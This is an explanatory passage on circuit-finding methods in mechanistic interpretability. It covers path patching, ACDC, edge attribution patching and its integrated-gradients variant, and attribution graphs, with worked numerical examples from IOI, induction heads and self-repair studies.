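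Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the result of ordinary activation patching an "indirect effect", while McGrath and colleagues call it the total effect. Mueller treats the prompt as the cause and the patched component as a mediator between the prompt and the output.

Patching an edge is more selective than patching a node, because only one reader receives the changed vector. The result includes the effect of every route that begins with that edge. Patching a path also specifies the later steps. In the example, patching the edge from the sender to the relay gives the same result as patching the path through the relay, because the relay's output has only one destination. If the relay also fed a third node, the edge's effect would include both routes.

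Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible explanations of a circuit that patching whole nodes can't tell apart. In the first, node A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Both nodes affect C in either case, but patching the direct path from A to C distinguishes the two, because that path has zero effect in the first.

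### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the IOI task. They used it to measure how much one attention head, the sender, affects a particular receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Their corrupted prompts replace the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appears twice. The procedure uses four runs.

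| Run | Prompt | What the researcher holds fixed | What the model recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupted | Nothing | Everything (save all activations) |
| 2 | Clean | Nothing | Everything (save all activations) |
| 3 | Clean | The sender at its corrupted value, every other head at its clean value | MLPs, layer normalisation and the receiver's input (save this input) |
| 4 | Clean | The receiver's input at the value saved in run 3 | Everything else, including all later heads |

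The effect of the path is the logit difference in run 4 minus the logit difference in run 2. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Run 3 computes what the receiver's input would be if the sender changed and no other head reacted. If the other heads weren't frozen, the sender's new output could also reach the receiver through them, and the result would mix several routes. In run 4 the sender is clean again, so only the receiver passes the change on. Everything after the receiver is left unfrozen to measure how the receiver's altered input affects the answer.

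Run 3 leaves the MLPs unfrozen, so a change that goes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as direct. Wang and colleagues were studying attention heads and deliberately left the MLPs unfrozen, but this makes their "direct" effect broader than the one McGrath and colleagues define. In a graph where every MLP is a separate node, one such result covers several paths and can't serve as the score of a single edge.

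Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy:

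y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

We can test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output by feeding the corrupted prompt to x₃ and the clean prompt to the other three inputs. If the network's output barely changes, the path through both layers is unimportant for these prompts. Patching f₀ as a node would also have changed its direct contribution to the network's output.

Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so testing every path individually is infeasible for most models. Researchers instead propose a set of important paths, corrupt all the others at once, and measure how much the output changes.

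Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. In "I missed you so bad I missed you so", such a head promotes "bad" as the next token. On this account, a head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The induction head, in the second layer, uses that information to attend to the token that followed the earlier "so", and copies it.

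In a two-layer model with no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss. That share rose to 48.6% after the researchers added paths through other first-layer heads that mostly pass on information about a token at its own position. It reached 55.2% when they allowed matches on the last three tokens, and 73.5% when they accounted for one head's separate tendency to repeat earlier tokens that are likely to recur. The standard account was right about the main parts but left out most of what they do on ordinary text.

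### Tracing the IOI circuit from the output

Wang and colleagues built their circuit backwards, starting with the heads that produce the answer. They used each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as the sender and the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The logit difference dropped sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer comes first, and both numbers count from 0). It rose when they patched 10.7 and 11.10, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

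Path patching shows that a head matters to a receiver but not what the head does, so each step needed further experiments. On average, the first three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, "Mary" in the running example. To test whether the heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of single names through each head and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

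Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. "Mary" comes before the second "John" in the sentence, so the keys at "Mary" probably contain little information about which name is repeated. They therefore used the name movers' queries at the last token as the receiver. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through this path. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence.

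The path patching result shows that these four heads influence where the name movers attend. Patching the heads as nodes would also have lowered the logit difference, but it wouldn't have distinguished this effect from the heads writing "Mary" into the output themselves.

Wang and colleagues then used ordinary activation patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads send. They replaced the four heads' outputs with values from prompts in which the position of the repeated name, its identity or both had changed. The resulting logit differences fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

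logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 when the two names are swapped. The heads' output to the name movers mostly carries information about which position to avoid, and only secondarily about which name. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, nearly the reverse of the normal 3.55.

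Tracing back two more steps completed the circuit. Four heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads. Two of the four attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". The keys of the induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

### Automating the search with ACDC

This kind of tracing takes a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm automates the repeated patching. It needs a graph of the model, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. Its default metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

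1. Start with the full graph, and sort the nodes so that the output comes first.
2. At the current node, pick an incoming edge and replace its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. Compute how far the output distribution now is from the full model's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If this divergence has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
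5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, and then move to the next node towards the input.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the edges removed so far have produced a divergence of 0.200. If corrupting the next edge raises it to 0.204, ACDC removes that edge. If corrupting the one after that raises it to 0.230, an increase of 0.026, ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total. Fifty removals that each add 0.009 raise the divergence by 0.45, so a finished circuit can be quite far from the full model even though each increase was below the threshold.

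ACDC tests edges one at a time, running the model on the whole set of prompts for each test. For GPT-2 small this can take up to about 32,000 tests, although an implementation can skip the inputs of any node already cut off from the output. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges, and each run takes far more compute. The search must also be repeated for each new threshold. Estimating patching effects with gradients avoids most of this computation.

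On Greater-Than, all 68 edges that ACDC kept were also in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. When they used the logit difference for IOI, ACDC missed the heads that work against the right answer, because removing them improves the logit difference and so counts as harmless. With KL divergence, any change in the output counts as damage, but ACDC still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

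Agreement with hand-made circuits, such as the 1,041-edge IOI circuit in this comparison, is also an imperfect test. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

### Why single effects need not add up

Ranking edges by their effects assumes that each effect is that edge's share of the behaviour. This works if the later nodes add up their inputs. Suppose instead that a node receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs either the larger or the smaller of them. Each input is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

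| Direction | Output | Patch a | Patch b | Patch both | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | a + b | −4 | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| Noising | max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Noising | min(a, b) | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Denoising | a + b | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Denoising | max(a, b) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Denoising | min(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the maximum, noising makes each input look unimportant, because the other still supplies the 4. With the minimum, noising attributes the whole effect to each input. Denoising reverses the pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern for OR and AND gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate. The "Nobel Peace" circuit is an AND gate, which is why noising did better there.

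ACDC partly avoids this problem because it keeps earlier removals in place. For max(a, b), it removes a because doing so doesn't change the output, then finds that removing b as well changes the output by 4. The circuit therefore keeps b and leaves out a, but it would have kept a instead if the algorithm had tested b first. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of the edges affected the result in one of their experiments.

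Testing a whole set of paths at once has the same limitation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that identical components decide by majority vote. With seven such components, any four reproduce the output perfectly, so a circuit that omits the other three can still pass a faithfulness test.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in the IOI circuit. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started to write the right name instead, and Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name movers. Even head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer, began to support it slightly.

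Before the knockout, patching the backup heads one at a time had only slight effects. The name movers still stood out, because run 3 of path patching freezes the other heads so they can't compensate. A researcher who had only knocked out the three name movers and looked at the final answer would have concluded that they barely mattered.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. It is still unclear why models learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

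McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. The first was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and the second was the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers.

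A layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect, partly because a later attention layer increased its own contribution. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 made up for some of the loss. Late MLPs also compensated. They normally reduce the top answer's logit, but they reduced it less when it was already lower. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would show a total effect of only about 0.6.

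Compensation by later components can distort a ranking of edges as well as shrink their measured effects. Components in the last few layers have almost nothing after them to compensate, so they keep nearly all of their measured effect, while those in the middle lose much of theirs. A ranking by total effect therefore probably favours late edges.

*The Hydra Effect* studied whole layers on one kind of prompt. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of general text. Many heads in the later layers also showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. This is fairly good news for patching, because a component that loses 70% of its measured effect can usually still be distinguished from the many components that have none.

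Whether the smaller number is wrong depends on the question. The total effect correctly predicts the result of removing the component. The direct effect, measured with everything else frozen, better measures what the component contributes while the model is intact, but it leaves out all the component's effects through later nodes.

### Causes that single tests miss

Mueller connects these problems to an old debate in philosophy about defining causes by what would have happened without them. If two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither throw caused the break under this definition. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, one rock breaks the bottle first, but the other would have broken it a moment later. Backup heads fit the description of preemption.

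Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because a researcher can remove the components already found and search again, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the backups. With overdetermination, removing any single component gives no hint of where to look. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The pure max(a, b) case may therefore be rare, and partial versions, in which each extra input adds less than the last, are probably more common.

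Mueller also argues that causal dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, an edge in a network can strongly affect the next node, and that node can strongly affect the output, even though patching the edge hardly changes the output.

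Mueller found a practical consequence in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for how Pythia-70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. The circuit's units were sparse autoencoder features. One feature, in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it, so the circuit couldn't explain how the model recognises a sequence. Mueller reran the method with this feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit included features for particular numbers in the first layer, followed by features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The original circuit had left out these earlier features because their measured effect on the final answer was too small.

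*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) is a more recent study that reports numbers for individual edges. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text, then checked whether the next state followed from the edited bit or the original. Their score, the share of answers that follow the edited bit minus the share that follow the original, averaged about 0.78.

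They then blocked attention edges, which connect two token positions in a particular layer, to find out which ones carried the edited bit forward. Blocking a single edge removed 94% of the score in one version of the puzzle, but no single edge removed nearly that much in the other. For each edge in a four-edge route, the table shows how much of the 0.78 disappeared when they blocked only that edge, and how much less disappeared when they blocked the other three edges instead of all four.

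| Edge | Removed when blocked alone | Loss when left out of the four-edge block |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four together | 0.532 | |

The four edges' individual effects add up to 0.472, slightly less than their joint effect of 0.532, but the ranking of the edges changes considerably. The layer 23 edge had the smallest effect on its own, yet leaving it out of the block reduced the joint effect by 0.258, more than leaving out any other edge except the one in layer 22. This is likely because layers 22 and 23 carry overlapping information, so either can partly compensate for the other. The layer 19 edge fell from second on its own to last within the block.

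Shih and colleagues chose the four edges before measuring these values on eight fresh sets of test items. Nearly all of 1,000 random sets of four edges removed less than this route did, with a median of 0.055. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of how the edges were chosen, although it comes from one model trained on an artificial task.

There are too many combinations of edges to test them all. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs alone. Wang and colleagues tried a check that needed less computation on their IOI circuit. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how well the two still did the task. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, performance should fall by similar amounts in both. It mostly did when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up sets one head at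 a time to make the gap as large as possible, found some sets whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's normal logit difference. The circuit was therefore still missing something the model uses, even though it had passed the faithfulness test.

Patching in both directions is an improvement that takes less compute. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it, and Mueller endorses it, because denoising can reveal redundant parts that noising hides. Searching again after removing the strongest components helps to find backups, but neither method is guaranteed to find everything. A large effect from a single patch is good evidence that an edge matters for the chosen prompts, but a small effect is weak grounds for leaving the edge out of an explanation, because it shows only that the model can work without that edge while the rest of the model is intact.

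## Estimating a patch from gradients

Measuring every edge's effect by exact patching takes 32,491 runs of GPT-2 small for each pair of prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a method, also called attribution patching, that estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It was developed in 2022 at the AI company Anthropic. Syed and colleagues built a circuit-finding method on the version for edges, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP).

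### A patch as a step along a slope

We can treat the metric M as a function of the vector that one edge carries into its reader. This vector is y_u, the output of node u, on the clean run and y′_u on the corrupted run. The exact effect of patching the edge is M(y′_u) − M(y_u).

A Taylor expansion writes the new value of M as the old value, plus a term for the slope, plus terms for the curvature:

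M(y′_u) = M(y_u) + (y′_u − y_u) · g_v + curvature terms

Here g_v is the gradient of the metric at the input of the reader, v. It has one number for each entry of that input, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as the entry rises. Attribution patching drops the curvature terms and keeps the first-order one:

estimated effect of edge u→v = (y′_u − y_u) · g_v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

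The gradient estimate is good for small changes and gets worse as the change grows, unless the metric M is linear. Suppose M = x² and the clean value of x is 3, so M is 9 and the slope is 6. If the corrupted value is 2.9, the estimate is −0.6 and the true effect is −0.59. If the corrupted value is 1, the estimate is −12 and the true effect is −8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes most of the error in real models to nonlinearities in the layers after the patch.

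Nanda mostly patches in the other direction, from clean into corrupted, and so takes the gradient on the corrupted run. With M = x², the slope at x = 1 is 2, so the estimated effect of going from 1 to 3 is 4, while the true effect is 8. Exact patching gives effects of the same size in both directions here, but the gradient estimates differ in size by a factor of three.

### Three passes for every edge

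EAP works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every node's output.
2. Run the clean prompt, save every node's output and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric, which works back through the network with the chain rule, and save the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, subtract the sender's clean output from its corrupted output, and take the dot product with the gradient at the reader's input.

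The last step is only arithmetic on saved vectors. Researchers repeat it at each token position, add up the results, and average over many pairs of prompts.

One gradient per reader is enough because a reader's input is a sum. Raising an entry of any term by 1 raises the same entry of the sum by 1, so the metric has the same gradient with respect to every incoming edge. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 inputs that receive edges (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the final step). At each token position, 157 differences and 445 gradients are therefore enough to compute all 32,491 edge scores.

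The gradient has to be taken with respect to that reader's input alone. The usual gradient at a point in the residual stream combines the effects of every later node that reads from it. Nanda suggests imagining that the reader has its own copy of the stream. The gradient at this copy covers only the routes that begin with an edge into that reader, the same routes that exact edge patching measures.

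A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. For GPT-2 small, that is roughly 1/8,000 of the compute needed to patch every edge. In a similar example from Nanda, patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, about 30,000 times the compute of the estimate. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole layers first and then split up only the important ones.

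Because gradient estimates take little compute, they make it practical to study much larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) scored every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language and reasoning. They then tested the scores by replacing the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with values from altered prompts. Accuracy on other tasks of the same broad kind fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. The estimates had found neurons that matter, although this test can't show how many important neurons they missed.

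### What the difference and the gradient contribute

The formula accounts for two things that activation magnitude does not. The difference measures what changes between the prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to each entry of the reader's input. In the three-edge example, M = 0.1 s₁ + 2 s₂, so the gradient at the reader's input is (0.1, 2) for all three edges.

| Edge | Clean vector | Size | Corrupted minus clean | Estimated effect | Activation × gradient |
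|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 0) | 50 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, −4) | −8 | 4 |
| C | (20, −1) | 20.02 | (−40, 2) | 0 | 0 |

EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their estimates, so edges A, B and C score 0, 8 and 0. Edge A scores zero because nothing on it changes. Edge C changes the most, but the two terms in its estimate cancel: −40 × 0.1 + 2 × 2 = 0. The estimates ignore curvature, but they match the exact effects here because M is linear.

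In a real model, the gradient differs between receiving nodes, so EAP can give different scores to edges that leave the same node. The gradient also corrects the bias towards late edges, because layer normalisation makes the metric less sensitive to a given change when the residual stream has a larger norm.

### The replacement value inside the formula

The difference contains the choice of replacement. For any replacement vector r, the estimate is

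(r − y_u) · g_v

EAP normally sets r to the corrupted activation. Setting r to zero instead gives −y_u · g_v, the negative of activation times gradient. The last column of the table omits the minus sign and lists 5, 4 and 0. Edge A now ranks first because deleting it would lower M by 5. If r is the average of the clean and corrupted vectors, the estimated effects are 0, −4 and 0.

Activation times gradient therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation. This is easy to miss because some recent papers give it as the formula for EAP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes EAP as the dot product of an edge's activation with its gradient. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives the same formula for the basic method, but then uses a variant with a corrupted baseline. For the three edges, this formula gives 5, 4 and 0, while Syed and colleagues' formula gives 0,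 8 and 0.

Both versions have precedents in older work on which parts of an input matter to a network. Hanna and colleagues note that EAP is essentially a known method for scoring input tokens, which multiplies a gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a baseline. *MINAR* (2026), which looks for circuits in graph neural networks, compares the relation between EAP and exact patching to that between input times gradient and occlusion. Occlusion means covering part of an input and running the network again.

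A practical advantage of the zero version is that it needs no corrupted prompt. Nanda applied it to attention by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. Many heads put a lot of weight on irrelevant tokens, but those connections had small gradients and got low scores, so the important connections stood out. The drawback is that the zero version doesn't cancel out the parts of the model that work the same way on clean and corrupted prompts. On the IOI task, the scores seemed to include connections that help the model work out that a name should come next, not just those that help it choose which name.

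### Edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use a version of activation times gradient whose target is another part of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to show how a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt. Most of the nodes are features of a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the model's MLP outputs with only a few features active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

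The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge weight = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the effective weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source's activation. Ameisen and colleagues make the effective weight constant by freezing the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as separate error nodes, so that the graph gives exactly the same output as the model.

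With everything else frozen, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose two sources have activations of 2 and 3 and effective weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 1.0 and −0.6, so the target's input is 0.4. Turning off the first source lowers this input by exactly 1.0. But the target only becomes active when its input passes a threshold, so edges give the exact effect of a source on the target's input, but not effects that pass through several features.

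To score those longer routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled values along each path to the output and add up the products. If a feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit, that path adds 0.2 to the first feature's score. Because the method uses absolute values, two paths with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

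The implied replacement is zero, meaning the feature is off. Zero is a more natural replacement for a feature than for a whole attention head, because features are off most of the time. In the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active at each token.

It also misses the effect of a source being inactive, because edges from an inactive source always have zero weight. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer and that known names switch off. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". EAP also uses differences between prompts.

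Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes each score as the product of a query and a key, then turns the scores into weights. The query and key are both sums of contributions from features, so each score splits into one term for each pair of features. For the "Sally" prompt, important terms involved a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed this feature in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and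 predicted common names for aunts instead.

The method explains the attention scores but not how positions compete when those scores are turned into weights. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer to work out which heads carry each edge. In this version, attributions through an MLP are no longer linear, so those edges are approximations again.

### Checking the graphs with interventions

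An attribution graph describes a partly frozen copy of the model, so researchers have to check it against the model itself. They change a feature's activation, run the model, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can both compute the graph's edges and set features to chosen values.

In one check, Ameisen and colleagues used the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as one would expect if the model computes them along separate paths. The new last digit also matches 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the graph didn't capture everything.

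Ameisen and colleagues also compared three scores by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the output changed. Influence over all paths predicted the change best, followed by the weight of the direct edge to the output, then activation size. For effects on other features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change.

Some of this agreement comes from keeping attention frozen in the experiments. This makes a direct edge almost certain to pass, so only effects at least one step further away test the graph. The graph's predictions of these effects get worse with distance. When the researchers disturbed the frozen copy and the real model in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over the following layers. In many experiments, setting features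 to zero wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* similarly supports the method's ability to find real structure, but suggests that transcoders may break a computation down differently from the model.

### EAP compared with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. Two were IOI and Greater-Than. The third was completing a docstring, the text that describes a function in Python code, in a small four-layer model. They treated these circuits as correct and varied the number of edges that EAP kept. At each setting, they computed the share of the circuit's edges that EAP found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is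 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

EAP had a larger area than ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did best on docstrings. The distribution of the scores may explain this difference. The table shows the scores' standard deviation for edges inside and outside the hand-made circuits.

| Task | Inside the circuit | Outside the circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
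| IOI | 0.1403 | 0.0083 | 17 |
| Greater-Than | 0.0270 | 0.0022 | 12 |
| Docstring | 0.8054 | 0.2127 | 4 |

On IOI, only six edges outside the circuit had scores above 0.25 in absolute value. On docstrings, the two groups overlapped much more.

The signs of the IOI scores also matched the heads' roles. Edges from the name movers averaged −0.09, so corrupting them hurts the right answer. Edges from the heads that work against the right answer averaged +0.31. Because EAP ranks edges by absolute value, it can keep these heads, which ACDC missed when it used the logit difference.

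Surprisingly, EAP did better than a method based on exact patches even though its approximation was not very accurate. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on the docstring task, they found an R² of 0.27, meaning the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects.

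A ranking can still be correct despite errors like these. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged, and most edges have effects so close to zero that even a rough estimate puts them below the important ones. ACDC also has weaknesses, such as its sensitivity to the order in which it tests edges. The test only measured agreement with imperfect hand-made circuits, so it didn't show that EAP's circuits could do the tasks better.

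### Why KL divergence gives no gradient

Syed and colleagues couldn't use KL divergence with EAP, although Conmy and colleagues recommend it for ACDC. Before any patch, the model's output hasn't changed, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so every edge gets a score of zero.

The curve x² is also flat at x = 0. Moving to x = 2 raises it to 4, but a linear estimate from x = 0 gives no change. Exact patching doesn't have this problem because it measures the divergence after the patch. EAP therefore needs a metric with a nonzero slope on the clean run, such as the logit difference. This is a restriction because a logit difference requires the researcher to specify right and wrong answers, while KL divergence works for any task. Hanna and colleagues avoid the problem by taking gradients at points between the two prompts, where the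 divergence is no longer at its minimum.

### Nanda's reservations

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers should then test with real interventions. In experiments on IOI in GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the results of exact patching for the outputs of heads and of most layers, and for queries, keys and values. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP.

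Layer normalisation explains part of this. It rescales the stream to a fixed length, so its slope is zero along the stream's direction. Suppose the metric is the first entry of the stream after scaling it to length 1. Replacing a stream of (10, 0) with (−10, 0) changes the metric from 1 to −1, but the gradient predicts no change. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and points in a different direction, so this error matters much less when patching one head.

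A linear estimate can fail at the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this MLP acts largely as an extension of the embedding, and there may be no meaningful midpoint between the embeddings of two words. Patching a single edge is a smaller change than patching a whole node, so a linear estimate is more plausible, but it can still be inaccurate for edges from the embedding. The worst errors that Syed and colleagues examined on the docstring task all involved such edges.

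Nanda also warns that the estimates ignore interactions. Suppose a node outputs a × b, and both inputs are 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean run, EAP correctly estimates that corrupting either input alone changes the output by −4. Adding the two estimates gives −8, but corrupting both inputs changes the output by only −4. On the corrupted run, both gradients are 0, so EAP estimates that neither input has an effect, although restoring both raises the output by 4. Exact patching also misses these interactions when researchers patch one input at a time.

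The linear estimate's error may help with backup heads, which can hide an effect from exact patching. Nanda argues that the estimate is still likely to give such heads a large score, perhaps with the wrong sign, because the compensation involves strong nonlinear responses that cancel only once the patch is complete.

For a first search, Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives, because later patching can rule out an unimportant edge that scored too high. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard most of the edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This combination recovered the hand-made circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend using the two methods in that order.

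## When the gradient estimate is wrong, and how it is corrected

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gave exact effects for the three edges because M is linear. Suppose instead that the reader can't output more than 6, so that the metric becomes

M = min(0.1 s₁ + 2 s₂, 6)

On the clean prompt, the sum is 9, so M is capped at 6. Replacing B's vector with its corrupted one lowers both the sum and M to 1, an effect of −5 on M. But the gradient on the clean run is zero, because a small change to the sum leaves it above the cap. EAP therefore gives B a score of 0, the same as A and C.

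Researchers call this problem saturation. It occurs wherever a function flattens out, and transformers have many such places, including attention weights close to 0 or 1.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

The gradient is zero at the clean point, but it does not stay zero all the way to the corrupted point. The table divides the path of B's vector from its clean value to its corrupted value into five equal steps and shows the midpoint of each.

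| Share of the way to the corrupted value | Sum before the cap | M | Slope of M with respect to s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |

The average slope is 1.2. B's second entry changes by −4, so the estimate is −4.8, close to the true −5. With more points, the estimate converges to −5. This averaging is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score the parts of a network's input.

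Hanna and colleagues combined integrated gradients with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. The score of an edge from u to v is

(y′_u − y_u) · (1/m) Σₖ g_v(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and g_v is the gradient at the reader's input when the model runs on a blend of the two. These blends don't correspond to any real text, but the model can still process them. With m = 1, the gradient is computed only at the clean prompt, so the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP.

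They compared the faithfulness of circuits from the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small.

| Task | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The earlier sentence about John and Mary | With logit difference, both levelled off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Similar, and both eventually passed 0.8 |
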